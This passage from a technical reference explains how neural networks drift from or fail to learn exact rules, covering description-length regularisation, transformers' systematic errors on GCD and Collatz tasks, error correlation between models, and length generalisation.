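This can happen because the training strings are a random sample. Lan and colleagues generated them so that each a had a 70% chance of being followed by another a and a 30% chance of being followed by b. Under the true rule, these probabilities stay the same however long the string gets. But the longest training string had 21 a's, so in the sample the 21st a was always followed by b. A network that gave b a probability of 100% at that point would fit the sample better than the true rule does, encoding each such string in about 1.7 fewer bits. It would also give all longer strings a probability of zero. A larger sample would move the cut-off further out but wouldn't remove it.

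The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the loss to discourage overfitting, or fitting chance features of the sample. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. Neither suits the perfect LSTM, which needs large weights to keep its count. These penalties also don't penalise the detail in a weight's decimal places, so a small weight can still hold a lot of it.

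### Charging for every bit

The alternative is to charge for description length. The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data D with the network's help. The second term is the cross-entropy loss measured in bits and added up over the data. A network that predicts the data well makes it small, but each extra detail in the network has to save more bits there than it costs in |H|.

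Lan and colleagues write every weight as a fraction and use a code in which a whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits. With one more bit for the sign, 3/10 takes 15 bits and 8/25 takes 21.

Suppose a model needs only one number, the chance that b comes next. The true value is 3/10, but in a sample of 1,000 symbols b came up 320 times. Changing the stored number to 8/25 saves 1.4 bits on the data but adds 6 bits to the model, so the true value gives a smaller total. If b came up 3,200 times in 10,000, the change would save 13.6 bits on the data and reduce the total, but the excess would then be too large to attribute to chance.

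Lan and colleagues tested each penalty around the perfect LSTM by changing the network's weights in random directions and recomputing the penalised loss. With L1 or L2, some neighbouring networks had a lower loss and usually a lower accuracy. With description length, the perfect network had the lowest loss. However, random changes turn round numbers into long fractions, which lengthen the description, so almost any network with simple weights, including a wrong one, would look like a minimum in this test.

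### Three experiments from perfect starts

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, ran a harder test by searching for better networks. They used six formal languages. Besides the a's and b's, these included correctly matched brackets of one or two kinds, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a toy version of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language they had a "golden" network whose probabilities match the true ones. The networks are recurrent, but unusually, each neuron can have its own activation function and connect to any other.

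The description-length penalty changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it. The first experiment instead used a genetic algorithm, which kept a large population of networks that initially included the golden one. The algorithm repeatedly compared two networks on the penalised loss and replaced the worse one with a slightly altered copy of the better one. Alterations could change weights and add or remove neurons and connections. In the second experiment, the whole population began as copies of the golden network, and only weights and biases (constants added to a neuron's sum) could change.

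The score is the average number of bits the final network needs per test string. Even a perfect network needs some bits because the strings are random; for the a's and b's, the minimum is 2.94. The table shows the percentage by which the final networks' scores were above the minimum for four of the six languages.

| Language | What could change | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
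| a's then b's | everything | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a's then b's | weights only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| One kind of bracket | everything | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| One kind of bracket | weights only | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Two kinds of bracket | everything | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Two kinds of bracket | weights only | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Toy English | everything | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |
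| Toy English | weights only | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

Networks trained to minimize description length stayed perfect or nearly so, while those trained with the other methods mostly did not. When only the weights could change, the differences between methods almost disappeared for languages that need only counting, but remained large for toy English. Much of the damage in the counting languages therefore came from allowing changes that added parts to the network, which training normally doesn't allow.

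A network can come within a small percentage of the best score and still have the wrong rule, because long strings are rare and have little effect on the score. Where a network gave the correct symbol a probability of zero, Abudy and colleagues replaced the zero with one in ten billion, which adds 33 bits for that symbol. A network that was otherwise perfect but ruled out every string with 25 or more a's would exceed the best score by only about 0.2%. The L1 network in the first row has the same figure, and it assigned a probability of zero to at least one correct symbol.

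Minimising description length can also favour a wrong network. For two kinds of bracket, the first experiment ended with a network that takes 327 bits to write down, while the second found a version with a perfect score that takes 490. The shorter network needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so its total was lower even though it was slightly wrong. Those extra bits increase with the number of strings, while the 163 bits saved on the network stay fixed, so a sample of several thousand strings, instead of the 500 or so used here, should reverse the result.

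The starting points also helped this method. For four of the six languages, the golden networks came from earlier searches that had also minimised description length, so it isn't surprising that the same objective left them in place. The nested sums and toy English are better evidence because Abudy and colleagues built those networks by hand. The first search cut both networks to less than half their original description length. Its network for the sums remained essentially perfect, but the one for toy English was 2% off and gave at least one correct symbol a probability of zero.

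### What gradient descent did

The third experiment is closest to ordinary practice. Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent from golden networks for three languages and trained for 1,000 passes with L1, L2 or no penalty. The table again gives the percentage by which each test score exceeds the best possible one.

| Language | At the start | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's then b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
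| a's, b's, then c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

All nine runs moved away from the golden network, but most did not move far. Without a penalty, the loss on the training strings fell slightly and the test score got slightly worse, as expected if the network was fitting chance patterns in the sample.

Five of the six networks trained with L1 or L2 also became worse on the training strings, whereas overfitting would have made them better. The figures therefore don't fit Abudy and colleagues' description of these results as another failure to prevent overfitting. The penalty was pulling the weights away from the values needed for the rule, and a weaker penalty might have done less harm. The runs were also too short to show where the weights would end up. In the L2 run on a's and b's, the sum of the squared weights fell only from 719 to 708.

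The experiments show that the usual training objectives don't keep a network at the true rule, even when it starts there. They are weaker evidence of how badly an ordinary network would fail, because the networks were tiny, the listed settings include only one random seed, and the bracket tests used strings of at most 10 symbols, although training strings could have up to 200.

### When the answers are certain

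A perfect network can drift away from the exact solution even when every training label is certain, so random strings are only part of the problem. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, who started a transformer at weights that solve a logical reasoning problem exactly and found that further training on examples of the same problem could make it inexact.

With cross-entropy, the loss on a correct answer never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the network to be more confident. In simple networks, this leads to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples on both sides. György and colleagues point out that this boundary usually differs from the true one unless the data set is very large or carefully chosen.

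The comparison task from the start of this reference shows how. Suppose there are only two training pairs, (4, 1) with the label yes and (1, 2) with the label no. The exact weights, 1 and −1, give sums of 3 and −1, so both answers are right, but the second is right by a smaller margin. The weights 3 and −5 give 7 and −7. For a fair comparison, scale the exact weights up to 4.12 and −4.12, so that both sets of weights have the same sum of squares. The loss on the two pairs is then 0.016 for the exact weights and 0.0018 for 3 and −5. Gradient descent that starts at the exact weights will therefore drift towards the ratio 3 to −5. With the weights 3 and −5, the sum for (5, 4) is −5, so the network wrongly answers no.

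More training pairs close to the diagonal would hold the boundary in place. On a finite table, the weights can move a little without changing any answer, which may be one reason the networks for modular addition could be perfect under the same loss.

### Finding the rule from a random start

Keeping a perfect network is easier than finding one. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, which Abudy and colleagues did not test, on parity with a description-length penalty that gradient descent can use. The penalty is small for weights that cluster around a few shared values or whose exact size doesn't matter. The test used longer strings than the training data.

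| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-set solution scored more than 3,000 times better on this objective, but networks trained from random weights did not come close to that score and did little better than guessing on longer strings. Abudy and colleagues blame the failures of trained networks on the objective, but a suitable objective was not enough here. In a simpler set-up, Shaw and colleagues found that the clusters of shared values merged into one during training, which removed most of the possible savings.

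Other search methods can do better than gradient descent on some tasks. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) generated data from random five-layer logic circuits with 32 input bits and 32 output bits. Instead of gradient descent, they used a solver that trains the network by satisfying a set of constraints, including one that effectively limits each neuron to about three inputs. With 256 or more examples, out of more than four billion possible inputs, the solver's accuracy on new inputs appeared to be approaching 100%. A standard network trained by gradient descent showed no such trend even with 512 examples. The comparison favors the solver because its constraints match the way the circuits were wired, and Elser and Lal present the gradient-descent results only as a baseline.

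Gradient descent can succeed too, if the training data include the steps of the calculation as well as the questions and answers. Papazov and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to operate on a grid of symbols, reading one cell at a time, writing a symbol and moving to a neighbouring cell. The training data recorded every action of a program doing schoolbook arithmetic. For binary addition, a network trained on 25 such records, with numbers of up to three digits, could add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested.

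They then converted the trained networks into finite tables of states and actions, and proved that these tables carry out the intended procedures on inputs of any length. The proof applies to the networks themselves only under extra assumptions about numerical stability, which they checked by experiment.

Their set-up avoids both causes of drift described above. The correct action at each step is certain, and the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and that action, so an exact network has zero loss and gradient descent would leave it unchanged. This doesn't explain how training finds an exact network from random weights, since a wrong network could also have zero loss on 25 records. But each record shows dozens of intermediate steps, so far fewer wrong procedures fit the records than would fit a list of sums and answers.

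## Recovering the learned rule from the wrong answers

A network that fails to learn the labelling function may still have learned some other definite rule. Its mistakes will then follow a pattern, and a researcher may be able to work out the rule from them without examining the weights. Number theory suits this method well because the right answers are easy to compute and a wrong number is more informative than a wrong yes or no. For instance, an answer exactly double the right one suggests that the network missed a division by two.

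### Greatest common divisors

Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides both of two numbers. For 8 and 12, that is 4. The inputs went up to a million and were written as digits in a chosen base. Accuracy ranged from about 61% in some prime bases to 96.8% in base 420. Network size hardly mattered. In base 30, a network with 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

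Charton grouped the test pairs by their correct answer, k, and found that three rules described almost everything the networks did:

1. The network gives the same answer, f(k), for almost all pairs (99.9%) whose greatest common divisor is k.
2. The values of k that it gets right are products of primes that divide the base (including 1).
3. For every k, f(k) is the largest of these correct values that divides k.

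In base 10, the network was correct when the answer was a product of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. It answered 10 when the right answer was 30, and 1 when the right answer was 7. The last digits of a number in base 10 show whether it is divisible by 2, 4, 5 or 10, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 7.

In base 11, the last digit shows only whether 11 divides a number. The numbers 22 and 33 are written as 20 and 30 in base 11. Both end in zero, so the network correctly answers 11. For 14 and 21 it answers 1 instead of 7, and for 66 and 99 it answers 11 instead of 33. Of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100, it gets only 1 and 11 right.

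The network still scores 61.8%, because small divisors are common. Two random integers have greatest common divisor k with probability 6/(π²k²). This is 60.8% for k = 1 and 0.5% for k = 11, or 61.3% in total, so a network that always answered 1 would do almost as well.

The same sum works for other bases:

| Base | Correct divisors up to 100 | Accuracy the rules imply | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
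| 11 | 2 | 61.3% | 61.8% |
| 15 | 9 | 71.2% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 7 | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 13 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| 30 | 27 | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The measured figures are all slightly higher than predicted, perhaps because Charton reports the best of six runs, which favours lucky test samples. The rules fit better than Charton's own comparison suggests, because that comparison used a mistaken formula for bases with more than one prime factor. The formula gives 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, and Charton attributed the lower measured accuracies to powers of primes that the network had not learned. Adding up the frequencies directly removes most of the discrepancy.

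Longer training in large bases added to the list of correct values without changing how the network used it. In one run in base 1,000, the loss stayed flat for about 100 rounds of 300,000 examples each. Accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds, and the network went on to learn the products of 3 and the earlier values. Charton compares this process to a sieve that sorts the pairs by one prime after another. The process is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, which uses repeated division. Two older kinds of network for sequences gave similar results, so the pattern isn't limited to transformers.

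In another experiment, Charton made all divisors from 1 to 100 equally common in the training data. In base 10, accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 81% to 6% to 4% over three successive rounds of training. Yet the wrong answers showed that the network was still sorting the pairs into the same groups. In each round, it gave a single answer to every pair whose greatest common divisor was not a multiple of 2 or 5, but that answer was 1 in the first of these rounds and 73 in the third. In normal training, the network learns to answer 1 for this group because 1 is by far the most common right answer. Here, 1 and 73 were equally common, so the data did not favour either.

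The pattern eventually broke down in base 1,000, where the network began to give 18 different answers within one group. The three rules no longer described its answers, although it later got 95 of the 100 divisors mostly right.

### The right score with the wrong errors

A proposed rule can match a network's accuracy but mispredict which inputs the network gets wrong. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, trained transformers to decide whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 12 is not squarefree because 4 divides it. The networks received only the number's remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes, which makes divisibility by 4 or 9 hard to detect. The best network scored 70.64%, compared with 60.79% for always answering yes.

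Lowry-Duda first suspected that the networks were reconstructing the number from its remainders, but several tests did not support that idea. Then a network that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 scored 70.1%, which suggested a cruder method. Even numbers are squarefree 40.5% of the time and odd numbers 81.1% of the time, so classifying every odd number as squarefree and every even number as not squarefree is therefore right 70.3% of the time.

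The odd-even rule matches the network's accuracy but not its errors. The rule correctly classifies 67% of squarefree numbers and 76% of the others. In Lowry-Duda's breakdown of 20,000 test numbers, the network with all 100 remainders correctly classified 78% and 59%. It must have classified at least a quarter of the even numbers as squarefree. This makes sense if it also used other small primes, as Lowry-Duda proposes. An even number with no small odd factors is squarefree almost half the time, so either answer would be right about equally often.

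Lowry-Duda notes that other mathematicians kept suggesting ways to *compute* the function, when the network only had to *predict* it. A correlation that would be useless in a proof can raise accuracy by ten percentage points.

### A calculation with two loops

The divisor networks chose from a short list of answers. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) gave transformers a task with millions of possible answers, based on the Collatz sequence. The sequence replaces a number n with n/2 if n is even and with (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd. A *long Collatz step* starts from an odd number, applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. A program that computes this step needs two loops, one for each stage, which run k and k′ times.

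Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and the second gives 13. So k is 3, k′ is 1 and the answer is 13. For any odd n, the answer is

((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′.

For n = 7 this is (27 − 1)/2, or 13. If a network used k = 2 instead, the formula would give 8.5, roughly two thirds of the right answer, and the network would have to round it. A mistake in k′ is easier to recognise. The long step from 13 goes up to 20, then halves twice, to 10 and then 5. A network that counted only one halving would answer 10, exactly twice the right answer.

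The end of n in binary determines both loop lengths. The number of 1s at the end is k, so 7, which is 111, has k = 3. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits also fix k′. These are the most common cases:

| Binary ending | Example | k | k′ | Share of odd numbers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 9 → 7 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1011 | 11 → 13 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
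| 1101 | 13 → 5 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 00111 | 7 → 13 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% | 56.25% |
| 00101 | 5 → 1 | 1 | 3 | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| 10011 | 19 → 11 | 2 | 2 | 6.25% | 68.75% |
| 101111 | 47 → 121 | 4 | 1 | 3.125% | 71.875% |

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion. Final accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. During training, accuracy rose in jumps to levels that were the same in every base and matched the running totals in the table. Base 11 stopped at 37%, and many other odd bases stopped at about 56% or 71%.

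Each jump came when a network learned another binary ending. Charton and Narayanan found that when they sorted the test numbers finely enough, a network got either more than 95% or less than 1% of each group right. The base-11 network, for example, had learned only the endings 001 and 1011. Networks did better in even bases because the last digits of a number in an even base determine at least part of its binary ending, whereas in an odd base the last binary digit depends on every digit.

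The Collatz networks learned to answer correctly for one whole class of numbers at a time. A network that was gradually approximating the formula would show a different pattern, which *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports in transformers trained on addition. The transformers' wrong answers formed a bell curve around the correct total, and the curve narrowed as training went on.

### Sorting the errors

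The first clue to the Collatz errors was that the network, working in base 27, often gave even answers, although the correct answer is always odd. It did so for 25,082 of 100,000 test numbers, which accounted for 88% of its errors. If the errors had been random, only about half would have been even. Charton and Narayanan then divided each wrong answer by the correct one and found that the ratio was usually exactly 2, 4 or 8, which meant the network had allowed for too few halvings.

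For each k up to 4, the model had learned a maximum value of k′, which it consistently used whenever the true k′ was larger. For k = 1 the maximum was 3, so a number that needed five halvings got only three, and the answer was four times too large.

This description implies how common each kind of answer should be, because the loop lengths k and k′ occur together in a share 1/2^(k+k′) of odd numbers:

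| Base-27 network | Share the rule implies | Share measured |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Too large by an exact power of two | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| Other errors | 6.3% | 7.0% |

Most of the remaining errors came from numbers whose first loop was longer than any the network had learned. In 92% of these cases, the network answered as if k were the largest value it had learned and k′ were 1.

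The pattern varied with the base:

| Networks | Usual error | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Odd bases | Too large by exactly a power of two | About 70% of errors in most bases, 33% in base 3 |
| Bases 22, 26 and 38 | Close to a power of two times the right answer, sometimes with the last digit missing | 78–82% of errors |
| Bases 19, 26, 27 and 38 | First loop cut to the longest one learned, with one halving | 82–92% of the errors left over |
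| Bases 24 and 32 | Within 1% of the right answer | 84% and 93% of errors |

In even bases, every correct answer in training ended in an odd digit. The networks' answers did too, even when this meant slightly changing an even result, so their wrong answers were only close to a power of two times the right answer.

Charton and Narayanan say that in over 90% of failures the network does the correct calculation with the wrong loop lengths. The categories add up to about 98% of errors for base 27 and 92% for base 26, so the claim holds for these networks, but it doesn't hold for the best ones. The base-24 network made only 243 errors in 100,000. Most of these answers were within 1% of the right one, and on average about half of their digits were correct, nearly all of them at the beginning or the end. These errors look like mistakes in the arithmetic itself, because an answer calculated with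 a wrong loop length would have been off by a factor such as 2 or 2/3.

In the terms used for Casper's task, the weaker networks learn a patchwork of partial rules, each exact for one pair of loop lengths. The whole learned function is nearly as definite as the labelling function, since it is the same formula with limits on k and k′.

Wrong answers don't always reveal a different rule, however. A network may have the right procedure and carry it out slightly inaccurately. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that this happens when large language models do long, repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. In their account, small errors in attention build up until they push the output over to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, and on two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an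 error can plausibly go. With two directions it becomes

1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 1 in 10,000, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The formula fitted three language models well on most of eight tasks, though it failed completely on one. Errors of this kind depend mainly on the task's length, but the Collatz errors depend on a number's binary ending, so the success rate can be nearly 100% for one number and nearly zero for another of the same length.

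### Agreement between networks

If two networks have learned the same wrong rule, they should fail on the same inputs. Charton and Narayanan compared the base-15 and base-17 networks, which both scored about 82%, on the same 100,000 numbers. Both networks were right on 80,997 and wrong on 16,955. Only one was right on the remaining 2,048.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) divides the overlap between two models' errors into the part expected by chance, which is the product of their error rates, and the part due to correlation. Each network here is wrong about 18% of the time, so by chance both would be wrong on about 3,200 numbers. The actual count is five times that, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.93 out of a possible 1.

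The two networks received different digits for every number, so they are unlikely to share a pattern that comes from the digits rather than the Collatz step. The count of 2,048 doesn't show whether they gave the same wrong answer when both failed. But about 13,500 of each network's answers were too large by a power of two. If both learned the same limits on k′, they should have given the same wrong answer in roughly 13,000 of their shared failures. Checking this would be a stronger test than checking whether they fail on the same inputs.

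### Errors that change with the random seed

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and compared their labels on new photographs. Two networks that each mislabel a third of the photographs would disagree on none of them if they made identical mistakes, and on two thirds if they never mislabeled the same one. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate.

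| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training examples | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights and training examples | 33.6% | 34.8% |

These figures are for photographs in ten categories, with 10,000 training examples. Networks trained on the same examples agreed much less often than one might have expected, so many of their mistakes evidently depended on the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The Collatz pair disagreed far less relative to its error rate. Even if the two networks gave different wrong answers on every shared failure outside the 13,000 or so, they would have disagreed on about 6% of inputs, a third of their error rate.

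Jiang and colleagues proved that, on average over runs, two runs disagree as often as one run is wrong, provided the runs as a group are *calibrated*. Calibrated means that if 70% of runs call each picture in some set a cat, then 70% of those pictures are cats. Suppose dog is the only other label. Two random runs disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of these pictures. One random run is wrong on 30% of the cats and 70% of the dogs, which is also 42% of the pictures.

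A shared wrong rule breaks this condition. Nearly every run would give the same wrong answer to a number with a long second loop. Disagreement much lower than the error rate is therefore a sign of systematic mistakes, and a researcher who knows the labelling function can measure both. Without the true labels, a researcher could mistake low disagreement for high accuracy. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, and that checking it on new data requires labels. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) adds that this line of work doesn't explain when independently trained networks will agree.

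Two runs trained on the same examples can make the same errors without having learned the same rule, because their data has the same gaps. For example, a learner that places each cut-off midway between the nearest examples would misplace it in the same way every time. Training on a different random selection of examples would move these errors, but not errors caused by a definite wrong rule. This would be a useful test for a network like Casper's, whose errors clustered at the curved boundaries.

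Language models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for legal questions. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. These figures show that the mistakes are systematic but don't identify a rule behind them. The models may have learned from similar text, or one wrong option may look more plausible than the others.

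Disagreement between runs can also mislead, because each run may follow a definite rule but not the same one. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a network could learn either to count brackets or to check the nesting. All 270 scored at least 99% on new strings of the same kind. On strings like "())(", which has equal numbers but is wrongly nested, some networks counted, some checked the nesting, and a few used only the first bracket. Networks with two or three layers could learn either counting or nesting, depending on their settings and random seed.

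Two runs from different groups would disagree on most of these strings. A researcher with only those two runs could easily mistake the disagreement for noise, but the groups become visible with many runs. Some seeds may also learn the rule while others don't. In one setting in *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), two of three runs learned the rule, while the third didn't and memorised more of its training data.

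### What the analyst has to know already

Charton and Narayanan could explain an answer that was double the correct value because they knew that the calculation ends with a series of halvings. They also had to notice that binary endings mattered, although most of their networks never received a number in binary, and then prove why. Someone with only the inputs and answers would have found the ratio of 2 but might not have understood it. Lowry-Duda's false starts show that a mathematician can easily start with an explanation that is too sophisticated. If a task has no such theory, a researcher may see that the errors are systematic but be unable to explain them.

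The networks may have learned numbers with short loops first because these are the simplest cases, or because they are the most common in the training data. Charton and Narayanan tried to separate the two explanations by making all values of k from 1 to 16 equally common. The networks in bases 24 and 48 then reached 100.0% accuracy, which suggests that they had previously failed on long loops because they had seen too few. The odd-base networks learned almost nothing, with accuracies of about 1% or less. So the sequence of steps in odd bases depends on the training distribution as well as the structure of the problem.

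Charton and Narayanan's observations give a nearly full account of the *function* the networks learned, though they describe them as a full account of the algorithms. The program that computes this function is still unknown, and two of their experiments show that it isn't obvious. An odd-base network behaves as if it had access to the binary ending of its input. But when they trained networks to convert numbers from one base to another, nearly all of them failed unless one base was a multiple or a power of the other. And when they trained odd-base networks to give just k and k′, the networks answered "1 and 1" every time and never improved. They suspect that training can't get past this easy answer, which is right a quarter of the time. Whatever the reason, a network's answers can fit a formula containing k and k′ without the network computing either number as a separate step.

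Li and colleagues found a similar gap when they looked inside their bracket networks. Networks that checked the nesting usually had attention heads that tracked where the nesting broke, so these heads predicted a network's answers on new strings well. But when the researchers disabled the heads, they found that some had been making the networks less likely to follow the nesting rule.

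## Tests on longer and rarer inputs than those in training

The Collatz networks made thousands of mistakes that researchers could study, but many networks make none on a test drawn from the training distribution. Such a network may still fail on inputs that were rare or absent in training, such as unusual short strings or strings longer than any it was trained on.

### Short strings behind a perfect test score

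A program can check that a simple email address has letters or digits, an @ sign, more letters or digits and then an ending such as .com. It reads one character at a time and only has to track its place in that sequence. A machine like this, with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them as it reads each symbol, is a *finite automaton*. About a dozen states are enough for these addresses.

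In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained an LSTM to recognise email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but it accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign.

They found these strings while trying to extract an automaton from the network. Their method uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, with the trained network as its teacher:

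1. L* picks strings, the network labels them, and L* builds the smallest automaton that fits the labels.
2. The researchers sort the network's internal states into a few groups, which gives them a second, rougher automaton.
3. They look for a string on which the two automata disagree and run the network on it. If the L* automaton was wrong, it gets the string as a counterexample. If the grouping was too coarse, they split a group and compare again.

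Every counterexample is therefore a string that the researchers have checked on the network itself.

For networks trained on seven small languages that researchers often use as benchmarks, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each. It also recovered the exact target language in 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated automata. A match between the extracted automaton and the target doesn't prove that the network agrees with them on every string. The method did not recover the correct automaton from the email network. After about three minutes, the candidate had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could describe what the network did.

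The test set missed the errors because it came from the same source as the training set. The shortest .net address that the generator could produce has nine characters, while "25.net" has six. The researchers created invalid strings by making up to nine random edits to valid addresses, and few of those strings would lose the @ sign and still look like the end of an address. When the researchers replaced their search with 400 seconds of random sampling, they found none of these errors. They report that such errors were common among networks with perfect scores.

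### Parity in steps and by shortcut

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time, as an automaton does. A transformer processes all positions at once in a fixed number of layers, so it can't take one step per symbol when the string has many more symbols than the transformer has layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies what it does instead.

The automaton for parity has two states, even and odd. It starts at even, switches whenever it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. On the string 1011 it goes to odd, odd, even and odd, so the answer is odd. It takes one step per bit, so a string of 100 bits takes 100 steps.

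A transformer with one layer can get the same answer in a different way. Attention gives every position equal weight, which yields the share of 1s, three quarters in this example. Multiplying that share by the length gives the count, 3. The layer of neurons then turns the count into "odd".

The problem with this method is the last step, deciding whether the number of ones is even or odd. Neurons that apply max(0, z) have no operation for the remainder after division by two, so they have to store the answer for each count separately (0 is even, 1 is odd, and so on). Training doesn't determine the answer for a count that never came up. Training on random strings of 100 bits may miss the high counts, since only about 1 in 62,000 such strings has more than 70 ones.

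Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it uses far fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. They proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only logarithmically with the string's length. These shortcuts can be exact at the length they were built for, so being a shortcut doesn't make a solution wrong.

In their experiments, shallow transformers trained on strings of length 100 exceeded 99% accuracy on all 19 automata, counting the best of 20 runs. But accuracy on parity fell when the share of 1s differed from the one half used in training, and the errors occurred on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. LSTMs stayed perfect in both tests. The LSTM that miscounted a's and b's had to store a growing count, whereas parity needs only two states. Transformers also stayed perfect if they learned to write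 down the state after every symbol and to attend mainly to recent positions. These results fit the counting shortcut well, although the researchers did not establish that the trained networks used it.

### Which tasks transfer to longer inputs

*Length generalisation* is success on inputs longer than any in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested it in ordinary transformers on seven tasks in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023).

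| Task | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | 60 | Nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Copy a sequence without repeated symbols | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sort numbers | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Find the most frequent of 52 symbols | 10 | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a sequence of only two symbols | various | Fails |
| Add two numbers | various | No better than chance at five or more extra tokens |
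| Parity | various | No better than chance at five or more extra tokens |

To explain the split, they used RASP-L, a restricted programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as finding the next one. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can express the rule at every length, the rule has a short RASP-L program, and no shorter program fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

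This is a simplicity bias, with simplicity defined by a measure made for transformers. Parity appears complex by this measure too, because it needs either a loop or a remainder, and nobody in the study could write a simple RASP-L program for it.

Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to make hard tasks easier. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs. For example, 381 + 618 is 999, but 381 + 619 is 1,000. If the network writes the answer backwards, each digit depends only on one pair of digits and a carry that it can work out from the previous step. With backwards answers and markers to pair up the digits, most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums, even those with the longest possible carries. For parity, Zhou and colleagues had the network write the running parity after each 1. Most runs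 then succeeded at length 50 once the training strings were longer than 35. But written steps help only when each step is easy for a transformer. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, steps that would seem natural to a person made the results worse.

The conjecture predicts success but doesn't describe what happens inside the network, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained weights resemble the RASP-L program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more sceptical. It predicts that a large transformer with random starting weights will mix many computations chaotically, so a short program could exist and still be hard to learn.

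### From a conjecture to theorems

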